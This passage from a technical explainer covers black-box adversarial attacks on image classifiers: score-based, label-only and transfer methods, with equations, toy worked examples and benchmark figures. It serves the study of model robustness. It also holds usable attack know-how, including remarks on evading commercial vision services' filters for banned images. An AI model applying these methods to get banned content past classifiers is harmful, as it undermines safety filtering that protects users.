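Both versions include an attack on Google Cloud Vision, which originally gave a photograph of skiers labels such as "skiing". Ilyas and colleagues started from a photograph of a dog and produced an image that looked like the skiers but received "dog" at 91% and "dog like mammal" at 87%, ahead of "snow" at 84%. The 2017 version also describes an untargeted attack on a photograph of a rifle, which Cloud Vision had labelled "weapon" and "firearm". Changing "rifle" to "firearm" would not have helped someone evade a filter, so the attack lowered the highest score among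 all gun-related labels. Cloud Vision no longer returned the original class for the altered image.

These demonstrations showed that an attacker could succeed without a full list of labels and without scores that behave like probabilities. Each demonstration used one image and a limit of ε = 0.1, twice that of the main experiments. No query count or success rate was reported.

### What an attacker knows about the gradient in advance

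If NES is close to the best method for an attacker who knows nothing about the gradient, then saving queries requires some prior knowledge about it. Ilyas and colleagues identified two useful kinds.

An attack can use the gradient from the previous step to help estimate the next one. The image barely changes between steps, so the gradient barely changes either, and the measured cosine similarity between successive gradients was typically about 0.9. NES discards this information and starts each estimate from scratch.

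An attacker can also save queries by using the structure of photographs. Neighbouring pixels tend to have similar values, and the confidence score's slopes at those pixels tend to be similar too. In tests, dividing the gradient into square tiles and replacing every slope with its tile's average left the gradient pointing in much the same direction, even when the tiles were large. An attacker can therefore treat each tile as a single pixel. Dividing a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels into tiles of 7 by 7 leaves 32 by 32 tiles in three colours, or 3,072 unknowns. Measuring all of them takes 6,144 queries instead of 301,056.

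This also explains why ZOO could begin with a coarse pattern. Eight neighbouring pixels usually push the score the same way, whereas the slopes of eight pixels picked from all over an image may cancel. Grouping pixels saves queries because of this spatial correlation. The gradient isn't sparse, or concentrated in a few pixels, so methods designed to find a handful of large values would not help much.

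The resulting attack uses bandit optimisation, a family of methods for making repeated choices when each one reveals only its own result. It keeps a running guess v at the gradient. In each round it draws a random pattern u and uses two queries to compare the guess shifted slightly towards u with the guess shifted slightly away from it. In simplified form, with L for the loss that the attacker wants to raise, δ for the size of the shift, h for the distance moved and η for the learning rate, the update is

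v ← v + η · [L(x + h(v + δu)) − L(x + h(v − δu))] / (δh) · u.

If the shift towards u does better, the attacker moves v towards u, and otherwise moves it away. The attacker then shifts the image slightly along v and keeps v for the next round. Because neighbouring pixels are similar, the attacker stores v as a grid of tiles and enlarges it before adding it to the image.

On Inception-v3, under an L∞ limit and a budget of 10,000 queries, untargeted NES attacks failed on 22.2% of images. Carrying over the gradient reduced the failure rate to 11.6%, and adding tiles reduced it to 4.6%. Carrying over the gradient alone raised the average number of queries slightly, from 1,735 to 1,781, because the improved attack also succeeded on harder images, which need more queries. On the images that NES could solve, it lowered the average to 1,214, and adding tiles lowered it to 703.

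### Keeping only the changes that help

An attacker can also skip the gradient and simply try changes. Random search proposes a change q and applies the rule

x ← x + q if s(x + q) < s(x), and otherwise leave x as it is,

where s is again the score of the correct label and every proposal stays within ε of the original. For a targeted attack, the rule keeps changes that raise the target's score.

SimBA, published in 2019, draws each change from a fixed set of patterns at right angles to one another, such as single pixels, and tries adding or subtracting it. In the three-pixel classifier, with changes of 0.25, the attacker's first query returns a score of 0.679. Raising a increases the score to 0.777, so the attacker tries lowering a instead, which gives 0.562. Raising c gives 0.593 and lowering it gives 0.531, so the attacker keeps c lowered. Raising b then gives 0.469, which flips the label.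 The attack takes six queries, the same number that finite differences used to measure the gradient before changing the image.

The advantage grows with the size of the image, because every successful query also improves the image. The changes can also be large, often as large as ε allows, so the shift in the score can still be detected despite some rounding or compression.

Square Attack, published in 2020, tries adding coloured squares of various sizes to the image. Each square changes neighbouring pixels in the same direction, much as the bandit attack's tiles do, but Square Attack doesn't need a model of the gradient.

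### Query counts in 2018 and 2026

Krone and colleagues ran SimBA, Square Attack and their own method, RIBA, on Inception-v3 at ε = 0.05. The table shows their results alongside those for NES and bandits from 2018. All are untargeted attacks on the same type of network with a budget of 10,000 queries, and the averages cover only successful attacks.

| Attack | Year of experiment | Success rate | Mean queries |
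|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 2018 | 77.8% | 1,735 |
| Bandits with tiles | 2018 | 95.4% | 1,117 |
| SimBA | 2026 | 84.8% | 1,567 |
| Square Attack | 2026 | 99.6% | 221 |
| RIBA | 2026 | 99.2% | 239 |

The two experiments used different samples of images, which could explain small differences between their results but probably not the gap between 1,117 and 221. Most of the improvement had happened by 2020, and Square Attack still had the lowest average on this network in 2026. Half of its successes took 31 queries or fewer.

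RIBA replaces some queries with computing on the attacker's own machine. It trains a very small neural network on the answers received so far to predict how well a given change will work. A second component proposes changes, and the attacker updates it 120 times per query so that its proposals better suit those predictions. Like ZOO, RIBA searches for a coarse pattern and enlarges it.

RIBA's advantage over Square Attack seems greatest on difficult images. On the hardest 5% for each method, RIBA averaged 2,069 queries and Square Attack 2,779. On ViT-B/16, a newer transformer network, RIBA had a lower median query count (79 against 102) but a higher average (311 against 204). Krone and colleagues suggest that Square Attack's starting pattern suits the older convolutional networks it was designed for.

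RIBA can also send several proposals at once. On CIFAR-10, batches of eight reduced the number of calls from 107 to 24, but 24 batches contain up to 192 images. The attacker would finish sooner but pay more on a service that charges by the image.

All these attacks work better on undefended networks. On a CIFAR-10 model trained to withstand adversarial examples, RIBA succeeded on only 18% of 100 images, with an average of 1,117 queries. A strong white-box attack did no better, so the low success rate was due to the model's robustness rather than RIBA's lack of access to the weights.

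Some recent attacks make visible changes to the image. *STROKE* (Gupta, Pandya and colleagues, 2026) draws small coloured rectangles that look like scratches, keeping the best of 25 candidates each time. Once the marks cover about 1% or 2% of the picture, the attack stops adding new ones and tries to replace existing ones. On ResNet-50, another common photograph classifier, the 2% version succeeded on 98.4% of images in an untargeted attack. It used an average of 796 queries, counting each failure as the full 10,000. Neither this average nor the limit on changes is comparable with those above, because a pixel under a scratch can change completely.

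Targeted attacks, which must produce a wrong label chosen in advance, remain much harder. With the same 2% setting and budget, Gupta and colleagues' targeted attacks succeeded 43.0% of the time on ResNet-50, 70.8% on ViT-B/16 and 80.0% on VGG-16, an older convolutional network, and averaged between 4,417 and 7,544 queries. The untargeted attacks on the same three networks succeeded at least 95% of the time and averaged between 176 and 1,131 queries.

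## How can an attack succeed when the service returns only a label?

An attacker who receives only a label can't see the small changes in confidence that guide a score-based attack. Raising pixel a of the three-pixel classifier by 0.01 increases the score from 0.679 to 0.684, but the label is "yes" both times.

If an attacker moves an image far enough in a suitable direction, the label changes, and a search can find the point where this happens. That point is closer in some directions than in others, so the attacker can compare distances instead of scores to find directions in which a smaller change to the image is enough.

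### Measuring the distance to the boundary

Let d be a direction, meaning a list with one entry for each pixel value. The distance from the original image x to the decision boundary in that direction is

g(d) = the smallest r > 0 for which f(x + rd) ≠ f(x),

where f gives the top label, as before. If the label never changes along the line, g(d) is infinite. When every entry of d is +1 or −1, moving a distance r changes every pixel value by exactly r, apart from values that would leave the range from 0 to 1, which the attacker cuts off at the limit. An untargeted attack then succeeds if it finds a direction for which g(d) is at most ε.

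The attacker measures this distance by binary search. Suppose the label is right at r = 0 and wrong at r = 1. The attacker queries the image at r = 0.5. If the label there is wrong, the boundary lies between 0 and 0.5; otherwise it lies between 0.5 and 1. Each further query halves the remaining range, so after ten queries it is 1/1,024 wide.

*Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) puts the usual number of queries at about 20. The difference probably comes from the units. RayS, one of the attacks described below, measures L2 distance, and changing all 150,528 values of a photograph by 1 gives an L2 distance of about 388. Narrowing a range of 388 to 0.001 takes 19 halvings, and RayS uses one more query to check that the direction is worth searching. If the service accepts only ordinary 8-bit images, an attacker cannot use this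 much precision. The line then contains at most 255 different altered pictures, so eight queries are enough.

If the label changes at more than one point along a line, binary search finds one of these points, but not necessarily the one nearest the original image. The attacker still gets a misclassified image, but it may be altered more than necessary.

### Recovering the gradient's signs from labels

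In the three-pixel classifier, the attacker starts from (0.5, 0.5, 0.5), which is labelled "yes", and tries the direction (−1, −1, −1), which darkens every pixel equally. The sum 2a − b + 0.5c falls from 0.75 by 1.5 per unit of distance, so it reaches zero and the label changes at a distance of 0.5, where the picture is completely black. The attacker doesn't know the formula but can find this distance by binary search.

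The attacker now flips one sign at a time and keeps a flip if it brings the boundary closer. Flipping the first sign gives (1, −1, −1), and the label stays "yes" however far the image moves. Flipping the second gives (−1, 1, −1), and the label is "no" at 0.25, "yes" at 0.125, "yes" at 0.1875 and "no" at 0.21875, as the search approaches the true distance of 0.214. From there, flipping the third sign would increase the distance to 0.3, and if the attacker flipped the first, the image would again never reach the boundary.

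No single flip helps any more, so the attacker stops at (−1, 1, −1). These signs are opposite to those of the gradient, (0.436, −0.218, 0.109), because the attack lowers the score. The attacker has therefore recovered the gradient's signs from labels alone. A step of 0.25 in this direction leads to (0.25, 0.75, 0.25), the same adversarial example that the white-box attack found. The attacker still doesn't know how large each slope is, but an attack under an L∞ limit needs only the signs.

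On a full-sized photograph, even one query for each sign would take 150,528 queries, and measuring every distance by binary search would take over a million. The published attacks differ mainly in how they avoid making so many queries.

### Following the boundary

Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, introduced the Boundary Attack, which they described as the first effective label-only attack on deep networks for natural images. The attack starts from an image that already has a wrong label, however little it resembles the original. For an untargeted attack, random noise usually works.

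The attack then takes a random sideways step, which keeps the image at the same distance from the original, followed by a small step towards the original. If the label is still wrong, the attacker keeps the new image. Otherwise, the attacker returns to the previous image and tries again. Over many steps, the image moves along the boundary and comes to look like the original. The attacker can also use the labels to set the step length. Close to a boundary that is nearly flat, about half the sideways steps should keep the wrong label, so if far fewer do, the steps are too long.

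In a test on 20 images, the Boundary Attack against ResNet-50 took an average of 1.2 million queries per image before it stopped improving. Its final changes to the images were about as small as those of two strong white-box attacks. An attacker who wanted only a change that people would hardly notice could stop much sooner. In one targeted example, Brendel and colleagues began with a photograph of a dalmatian and moved it towards a photograph of a cat. After about 10,000 queries, people could see only a cat, but the model still returned "dalmatian".

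An attack that ignores a model's scores can succeed against defences that stop gradient-based attacks. Some defences make the scores almost flat around each image, which leaves a gradient-based attack with no slope to follow but may hardly move the decision boundary. Brendel and colleagues tested one such defence, defensive distillation. The fast gradient sign method failed completely, but the Boundary Attack, which uses only labels, still worked. The changes it needed, measured in L2, were about 8% larger than without the defence on handwritten digits and 50% larger on CIFAR-10.

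The Boundary Attack wastes many queries, because it discards a step whenever the original label returns. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, found a way to use those answers too. Starting from an image on the boundary, the attacker sends B copies, each shifted slightly in a random direction u. A copy counts as +1 if its label is wrong and −1 if it has the original label. The attacker then computes

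v = (1/B) Σ φⱼuⱼ,

where φⱼ is the +1 or −1 for copy j. Sideways shifts are equally likely to end up on either side of the boundary, so they tend to cancel in the average. What remains is the boundary normal, the direction that leads straight across the boundary into the region of wrong labels. The calculation resembles the NES estimate for confidence scores, with a yes-or-no answer in place of a difference between scores.

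This works only at the boundary, because well inside a region every copy gets the same label and the average is just noise. HopSkipJump therefore repeatedly estimates the normal, jumps in that direction and uses binary search to return to the boundary along the line towards the original image. Each cycle should end closer to the original than the last.

HopSkipJump also saves time because the attacker can send the shifted copies in batches, whereas each step of the Boundary Attack depends on the answer to the previous one. Google's vision service allowed 1,800 requests a minute when HopSkipJump appeared. At that rate, sending 1.2 million queries for a single image would take more than 11 hours.

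### Comparing directions cheaply

*Sign-OPT* (Cheng, Singh and colleagues, 2019) also uses g(d), the distance from the original image to the decision boundary in direction d. An earlier attack, OPT, estimated how g changes by measuring it in pairs of nearby directions, with a binary search for each measurement. Sign-OPT needs to know only which of two distances is smaller, and that takes one query. If the boundary is at distance r in the current direction, the attacker moves the original image by r in the new direction and queries the service. A wrong label means that the boundary is closer in the new direction, while the original label suggests that it is farther away.

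For example, the boundary of the three-pixel classifier lies at 0.5 in the direction (−1, −1, −1). To test (−1, −0.9, −1), the attacker queries the image (0, 0.05, 0). The label is "no", so this direction is better. Sign-OPT makes about 200 such comparisons with random changes of direction, then adjusts the direction by adding the changes that helped and subtracting those that didn't. Cheng and colleagues reported that Sign-OPT took between a fifth and a tenth as many queries as the best earlier methods, which typically needed more than 20,000 per image.

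Sign-OPT still searches among all possible directions. *RayS* (Chen and Gu, 2020) considers only directions of +1s and −1s, because the best perturbation under an L∞ limit usually changes every pixel by the full amount allowed. It therefore uses the sign-flipping search from the three-pixel example, with two shortcuts.

RayS tests each flip with one query at the current best distance, and measures the new distance only if the label there is wrong. In the three-pixel example, it rejects three of the four flips after one query each. The search takes about 23 queries instead of about 50. An attacker with confidence scores needed six.

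RayS also flips large blocks of signs together, starting with the whole image, then trying halves, quarters and progressively smaller blocks. Like the tiles in score-based attacks, this works because neighbouring pixels often affect the score in the same direction. Given enough queries, the version that flips one pixel at a time reaches a direction that no single flip can improve. For a linear classifier, that direction matches the gradient's signs, but a deep network may have better directions that require several flips at once.

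When a flip passes the check, RayS still runs a binary search to find the new distance. Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *ADBA* that an attacker can choose the better of two directions without knowing exactly where either meets the boundary. ADBA creates two new directions by flipping two neighbouring blocks separately, then tests both at the current distance. If only one produces a wrong label, ADBA keeps that direction. If both do, it shortens the distance step by step until one fails, and keeps the other. If neither does, it keeps the old direction.

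In the three-pixel example, ADBA could compare flipping the second sign with flipping the third, both at a distance of 0.5. Flipping the second gives "no" and flipping the third gives "yes", so two queries are enough to choose between them. RayS would have used about nine more to locate the new boundary, even though the attacker only needs to know in the end that it lies within ε.

### Starting from a better direction

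RayS and ADBA begin with a direction of all +1s, which brightens every pixel equally. Liu and colleagues argued that this wastes queries, and their attack, DPAttack, uses the photograph to choose a starting direction before querying the service.

DPAttack divides the photograph into small square blocks and applies the discrete cosine transform, which JPEG compression also uses. The transform describes each block as a mixture of patterns, from smooth shading to fine stripes. DPAttack measures how much the strength of each pattern varies from block to block, generates random noise with the same variation, and converts the noise back into pixel changes. It uses the signs of those changes as the starting direction.

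The reasoning is that networks tend to be most sensitive to the patterns that vary most in ordinary photographs. The evidence is uneven. On ViT-B/32, a transformer network, the correlation between sensitivity and variation was between 0.81 and 0.93 for brightness and both colour channels. On ResNet-50, it was above 0.9 for the colour channels but only 0.03 for brightness, which affected the networks' predictions far more than colour did.

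The starting directions still worked well on ResNet-50. The boundary was 0.078 away on average, compared with 0.363 for random noise, 0.354 for ADBA's starting point and 0.518 for RayS's. The patchiness of the noise may itself help, since neighbouring pixels in a patch share a sign.

DPAttack also changes how the search groups pixels. RayS and ADBA divide the image into equal blocks, which may cut through the patches in the starting direction. If half of a block has the right signs and half has the wrong ones, flipping the whole block gains nothing. DPAttack instead flips each unbroken run of equal signs as a unit. Depending on the block size used for the transform, this leaves about 6,000 to 20,000 units on a full-sized photograph instead of 150,528 separate values.

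DPAttack's starting point and search method work best together. On a vision transformer with a budget of 500 queries, ADBA succeeded on 75.5% of images. Giving ADBA's search DPAttack's starting point raised this to 77.0%. DPAttack's search succeeded on 75.5% from ADBA's starting point, which has no patches for the search to preserve, and on 85.5% from DPAttack's own.

### How the methods compare

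Liu and colleagues compared these attacks on ResNet-50 using 200 ImageNet photographs. The attacks were untargeted, with ε = 0.05. The table gives attack success rates for the version of DPAttack that sets its block size automatically.

| Query budget | HopSkipJump | RayS | ADBA | DPAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 6.5% | 2.0% | 3.5% | 39.5% |
| 100 | 15.0% | 25.0% | 49.5% | 66.0% |
| 200 | 17.5% | 51.0% | 71.0% | 75.0% |
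| 1,000 | 20.5% | 89.5% | 93.5% | 97.5% |
| 5,000 | 21.0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

DPAttack's advantage is largest when the attacker can make only a few queries. With 100 queries, it succeeded on 33 more photographs than ADBA. With 1,000, it succeeded on only eight more, and chance could account for some of that difference. This version uses about 15 queries to choose the block size, so it can't succeed within ten. A version with a block size chosen in advance succeeded on 37% of the photographs within ten queries.

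Liu and colleagues ran the comparison themselves, so they had an interest in the result and controlled how each rival was set up. HopSkipJump is also at a disadvantage under an L∞ limit. Its inventors provided an L∞ version, but Chen and Gu say the method was designed for L2 and never optimised for L∞. An attack that minimises L2 distance may change a few pixels a lot and the rest hardly at all. If one pixel changes by 0.06, the attempt counts as a failure at ε = 0.05, even if the overall change is much smaller than RayS's.

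In *GuidedRay*, a separate team (Yuan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap between HopSkipJump and RayS. They ran untargeted attacks against another network, DenseNet-121, using 1,000 ImageNet photographs at ε = 0.03. Within 1,000 queries, HopSkipJump succeeded on 12.6% of the photographs, RayS on 67.6%, and Sign-OPT, another method built around L2 distance, on 4.9%.

The ranking is less clear on small images. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 50 queries, Liu and colleagues found that HopSkipJump succeeded on 24.5% of images, compared with 13.0% for ADBA and 8.0% for RayS. Both overtook HopSkipJump with larger budgets.

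The number of queries needed also depends on the model under attack. Liu and colleagues also attacked a large CLIP model, which classifies pictures by matching them to text descriptions. DPAttack succeeded on 50.0% of images within 100 queries and 78.5% within 1,000, but did not reach 100% until the budget was 40,000. ADBA also needed more queries on this model, succeeding on 20.5% of images within 100 queries and 61.0% within 1,000.

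Hiding scores may protect a provider less than earlier results suggested. In 2018, Ilyas and colleagues needed more than 200 times as many queries for a targeted attack with labels alone as with full scores. On ResNet-50, DPAttack succeeded on every photograph within 3,000 queries, using an average of 180 and a median of 39. Square Attack, which uses scores, averaged 221 queries on Inception-v3 at the same ε, with a median of 31. The networks and budgets differ, so the figures do not show that DPAttack is better. But they suggest that an attacker who would accept any wrong label now loses little by not seeing the scores, at least on an undefended laboratory model.

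Commercial services may behave differently, although Liu and colleagues report success on four of them as well. To disguise a banned picture, an attacker also has to keep sending versions that the service recognises as banned, and the service may flag those queries.

### Why a chosen label costs more

In an untargeted attack, almost any large change to a photograph produces some wrong label, so the attacker quickly finds a boundary to measure. A targeted attack has to find a direction that leads to one particular label, perhaps out of 1,000. Until it does, no query returns the target label, and the attacker can't tell which failed directions were better than others.

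In tests by Yuan and colleagues, RayS failed to find a starting direction in any of 1,000 targeted attacks on ImageNet, each allowed up to 10,000 queries.

A photograph that already has the target label can help the attacker choose a direction in which to change an image. An attacker who wants a cat labelled "dalmatian" can subtract the cat photograph from one of a dalmatian and use only the signs of the differences as the direction. Yuan and colleagues found that such directions led to the target label 10.1% of the time on ImageNet, compared with 0.5% for directions based on photographs of other things. Most of them fail because the sizes of the differences are lost, so a line from the cat photograph in that direction no longer passes through the dalmatian photograph.

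The GuidedRay attack therefore makes many variations of the target photograph by rotating, cropping or recolouring it, or adding noise, and tests each resulting direction with one query. When one produces the target label, GuidedRay switches to RayS's search to find directions in which the boundary is closer. With one target photograph, it found a starting direction within 10,000 queries in 42.0% of the ImageNet attacks.

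The table shows success rates against DenseNet-121 with a limit of ε = 0.2 for targeted attacks and 0.03 for untargeted ones. RayS and GuidedRay succeeded much less often in targeted attacks, even though the limit was more than six times as large. HopSkipJump succeeded more often in targeted attacks than in untargeted ones, but still less often than GuidedRay.

| Attack | Targeted, 1,000 queries | Targeted, 5,000 queries | Untargeted, 1,000 queries | Untargeted, 5,000 queries |
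|---|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 18.3% | 35.5% | 12.6% | 19.2% |
| RayS | 0% | 0% | 67.6% | 93.4% |
| GuidedRay | 24.6% | 40.2% | 67.6% | 93.9% |

At ε = 0.2, each pixel value can change by up to 51 on the 0 to 255 scale, which people would often notice. HopSkipJump comes much closer to GuidedRay in the targeted test because it starts from the target photograph and doesn't have to look for a direction that leads to the right label.

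The number of possible labels also affects how often an attack succeeds. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain images of the same size, but the first has 10 categories and the second has 100. At ε = 0.03 and with 5,000 queries, GuidedRay's targeted attacks succeeded on 81.0% of images from CIFAR-10 and 30.4% from CIFAR-100. A service with thousands of labels should therefore be harder to trick into returning the one an attacker chose.

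Finding a direction is not the only difficulty. Liu and colleagues note that the region for one label is narrower than the region of all wrong labels together and has a more curved boundary, so the search has less room to bring the image closer to the original. DPAttack's starting direction doesn't help much either, because it copies how strongly each pattern varies in the original photograph but contains no information about how the patterns would have to be arranged to resemble the target.

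Attackers can make up for some of this by collecting more photographs of the target. With 30 photographs instead of one, GuidedRay's success rate on ImageNet within 5,000 queries rose from 40.2% to 77.4%. Such photographs are easy to find for a common object but harder to find for a particular person's face or a rare disease.

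## Why can an image made to fool one model fool another?

Score-based and label-only attacks gather information about the hidden model by querying it. An attacker can avoid most of those queries by first working on a different model, called a surrogate. Many image classifiers are published with their weights, and any of them can serve as the surrogate. The attacker uses white-box steps to compute an adversarial example on the surrogate, then sends that image to the hidden model. If the hidden model also misclassifies it, the adversarial example has transferred, and the attack has taken one query.

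Suppose the hidden model is the three-pixel classifier, which uses the sum 2a − b + 0.5c, and the attacker has a surrogate that uses 1.8a − 1.2b − 0.2c. Both label the image (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) "yes", but the surrogate has the wrong sign for pixel c. With ε = 0.25, the fast gradient sign method lowers a and raises b and c, which gives (0.25, 0.75, 0.75). The surrogate's sum falls from 0.2 to −0.6, so its label flips. The hidden model's sum falls only from 0.75 to 0.125, so its label stays "yes". If the surrogate's weight for c had been positive, however small, the method would have produced (0.25, 0.75, 0.25), which fools the hidden model too.

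The share of adversarial examples that transfer from one model to another ranges from a few percent to almost 100%, depending on the models and the data, according to *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018), a report on a 2017 contest. *Adversarial Examples* (2017), a survey, ranks transfer as easiest between two copies of one architecture trained on different data, and hardest between networks trained for different tasks. An attacker with no suitable surrogate can train one on the hidden model's answers, but must query the model to get them.

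Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, ran one of the first large tests on ordinary photographs. Using 100 ImageNet pictures and five networks, they made untargeted adversarial examples on one network, the surrogate, and tried them on the other four, where they succeeded between 61% and 95% of the time. The changes were large, with a root-mean-square size of about 23 on the 0 to 255 scale. Examples with changes below 2 fooled the surrogate just as reliably but did not transfer well. An attacker who can't see the hidden model's decision boundary therefore has to push the image well past the surrogate's boundary.

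### Why a better attack on the surrogate can transfer worse

The fast gradient sign method takes one big step. An attacker with the surrogate's weights can do better by taking many small steps and recomputing the gradient after each one. *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (Dong, Liao and colleagues, 2017) compared the two approaches on 1,000 ImageNet photographs with a limit of 16/255 (about 0.06). The table gives success rates for untargeted attacks computed on Inception-v3.

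| Method | Inception-v3 (the surrogate) | Inception-v4 | Inception-ResNet-v2 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 72.3% | 28.2% | 26.2% | 25.3% |
| Ten steps | 100% | 22.8% | 19.9% | 16.2% |
| Ten steps with momentum | 100% | 48.8% | 48.0% | 35.6% |

Taking ten steps made the attack succeed every time on the surrogate but less often on the other models. Dong and colleagues call this overfitting, by analogy with training, where a model can fit its training data so closely that it learns accidental features of that data and does worse on new data. Small steps can likewise move an image into a region that only the surrogate mislabels.

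Momentum makes this less likely by giving the attack a memory. At each step the attacker computes

gₜ₊₁ = μgₜ + ∇J / ‖∇J‖₁

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + α · sign(gₜ₊₁),

where J is the surrogate's cost for the correct label, as before, and ‖∇J‖₁ is the sum of the sizes of the gradient's entries, which puts every gradient on the same scale. The step size α is ε divided by the number of steps, so the image can't leave the limit. The number μ sets how much of the past to keep. Transfer was best with μ at about 1, which simply adds up all the gradients so far.

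Suppose one pixel's scaled gradients over four steps are 0.4, 0.3, −0.1 and 0.3. Without momentum, the attacker moves the pixel back at the third step. With μ = 1, the running totals are 0.4, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.9, so the pixel keeps moving the same way. A gradient that persists over many steps is more likely to reflect something broad about the picture, while one that appears at a single point may be a quirk of the surrogate. Dong and colleagues found that successive updates pointed in more similar directions with momentum. They also mention that momentum may help because steady updates produce a larger total change within the same limit.

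Later methods look for images that stay adversarial under small changes. Some randomly resize, pad or rescale the image before computing each gradient. Others look for a flat region, where every nearby image also fools the surrogate, because another model's boundary is unlikely to lie in exactly the same place. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Deceptive Flatness*, point out that a region can look flat in the area the attacker sampled and still have a sharp edge just outside it. Their attack therefore penalises both large differences in loss and steep gradients nearby.

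### Several surrogates at once

An attacker can also make one image fool several surrogates together. Dong and colleagues average the networks' logits, which are the numbers a network computes just before converting them into probabilities:

l(x) = w₁l₁(x) + w₂l₂(x) + … + w_K l_K(x),

where the weights w add up to 1. The ensemble loss is J = −log p_y, where p_y is the probability that the averaged logits give to the correct label y. The attacker raises this loss with the same momentum steps.

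In the three-pixel example, suppose the attacker finds a second surrogate, 1.8a + 0.2b + 0.6c − 1, which has the right sign for c but the wrong one for b. Using it alone, the attacker lowers all three pixels to 0.25, where the hidden sum is 0.375, so this attack fails as the first did. The average of the two surrogates is 1.8a − 0.5b + 0.2c − 0.5, which has the right sign for every pixel. Using the average, the attacker moves to (0.25, 0.75, 0.25), and the hidden label flips.

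Averaging the surrogates' logits works because the surrogates make different mistakes, whereas a mistake they all shared would remain in the average. With three surrogates and momentum, Dong and colleagues fooled a fourth, held-out network on 69.6% to 87.9% of images, compared with 35.6% to 69.8% using a single surrogate. Averaging probabilities or losses instead gave somewhat lower rates. Networks trained to resist adversarial examples were harder to fool, but images made with six surrogates still fooled them 23.3% to 40.3% of the time. The method won both the targeted and untargeted attack contests in the 2017 competition.

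### What do the models have in common?

*Early Transferability of Adversarial Examples in Deep Neural Networks* (2022) states that adversarial examples will transfer between two models if the models' adversarial directions are strongly correlated, but can also transfer without such a correlation. An early explanation was that the models' gradients point in similar directions, because networks trained on the same task learn similar weights, so a step that raises the loss of one should raise the loss of another. Liu and colleagues tested this on their ImageNet networks and found that the gradients of different models were almost at right angles.

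Two models' gradients may be almost at right angles, with a cosine similarity that looks like zero on a chart, and still agree enough for an attack. In a space of 150,528 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.003, and the NES attack worked with gradient estimates whose similarity to the true gradient was roughly 0.01. Juuti and colleagues cite later work which found that the similarity between two models' gradients reliably predicts whether attacks transfer between them.

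Another explanation is that different models have similar decision boundaries. Liu and colleagues changed a photograph of an anemone fish along two directions, VGG-16's gradient and a random one, and mapped the labels that five networks gave. The regions where the networks labelled the image correctly had nearly the same borders, and along the gradient the first wrong label from all three ResNets was "orange". Only VGG-16 had a small hole of wrong labels inside its correct region. An image in that hole would fool only VGG-16. Momentum and ensembles are meant to avoid this kind of overfitting.

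The map covers only a thin slice of the space around one photograph. *Adversarial Machine Learning in Image Classification* (2020) describes a broader measurement, in which the boundaries of two models were closer to each other, on average, than any inputs were to the boundaries. An image pushed a little past one boundary would then usually be past the other too. But *Security and Privacy for Artificial Intelligence* (2021) cites experiments in which models had adversarial examples that did not transfer, so matching boundaries are not inevitable. The measurement also doesn't explain why separately trained networks have such similar boundaries.

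Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that the cause is in the data. Photographs contain faint patterns that predict the label well but mean nothing to people. Write y for the correct label, +1 or −1, and f(x) for the strength of some pattern in image x. The pattern is useful but fragile if

E[y · f(x)] > 0 but E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] < 0,

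where E is the average over images and δ is any change within the limit. The pattern normally points to the correct label, but an attacker can reverse it with a change too small to notice. Training rewards a network for using any pattern that predicts the label. Two networks trained on similar pictures will therefore pick up many of the same fragile patterns, and an attacker who reverses them fools both.

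"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" tested whether a network can learn from the faint changes that fool a classifier. Each CIFAR-10 picture was altered until a standard classifier gave it a wrong label chosen by a fixed rule, such as "cat" for every dog, and that label was then recorded as correct. The altered dogs still looked like dogs to people. A new network trained only on these pictures classified 43.7% of ordinary test pictures correctly, where guessing among the ten categories would score 10%. Learning from the visible dogs would have taught it to call dogs cats, so it must have learned from the faint changes. When the wrong labels were chosen at random instead of by a rule, accuracy was 63.3%.

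There is less evidence on transfer itself. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on pictures altered to fool a ResNet-50. The architectures that learned most from these pictures were also the ones that ResNet-50's adversarial examples fooled most often, but with only five architectures, the pattern is no more than suggestive. They also cite Nakkiran, who built adversarial examples designed not to transfer and found that a network could learn nothing useful from them. This supports the explanation of transfer, but it also means that some adversarial examples do not rely on shared fragile patterns.

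*Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2018) identifies two main factors that affect whether an attack transfers: the complexity of the surrogate and how vulnerable the target model is to begin with. The second factor fits the idea of fragile patterns, since a network that relies on them less should be harder to fool with images made on any surrogate.

A newer proposal concerns how networks store what they learn. A network may need to represent more features than it has dimensions, so it gives them overlapping directions, an arrangement called superposition. If feature i has activation aᵢ and direction vᵢ, the network's reading of feature j is

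aⱼ + Σ aᵢ(vⱼ · vᵢ), summed over all i other than j.

When a network's features overlap, each one picks up interference from the others. An attacker can change many unrelated features slightly so that their interference adds up and changes the model's decision. Networks whose features overlap in the same way will have the same weakness.

*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) tested this in toy networks that had to represent seven classes in two dimensions. When the inputs were unrelated, each network arranged the classes differently and only 5% of attacks transferred. When the data had a strong pattern of which inputs occurred together, the networks all learned nearly the same arrangement and 98% of attacks transferred. When toy networks had as many dimensions as classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial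 examples.

The evidence from real image classifiers was weaker. On CIFAR-10, the overlaps in a network's last layer predicted the structure of attacks very well when that layer had two dimensions (a correlation of 0.89) but poorly when it had ten (0.16). Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition can by itself cause adversarial examples, not that it always does. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) goes further and treats superposition as a possible primary cause, but acknowledges that no explanation is widely accepted. The accounts are compatible, because shared data could lead networks to the same fragile patterns and overlaps, which would make their boundaries similar.

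### Why a chosen label rarely transfers

Only 0% to 4% of Liu and colleagues' targeted examples got the intended label from a network other than the surrogate. Many of the rest may have fooled the other network into giving a different wrong label.

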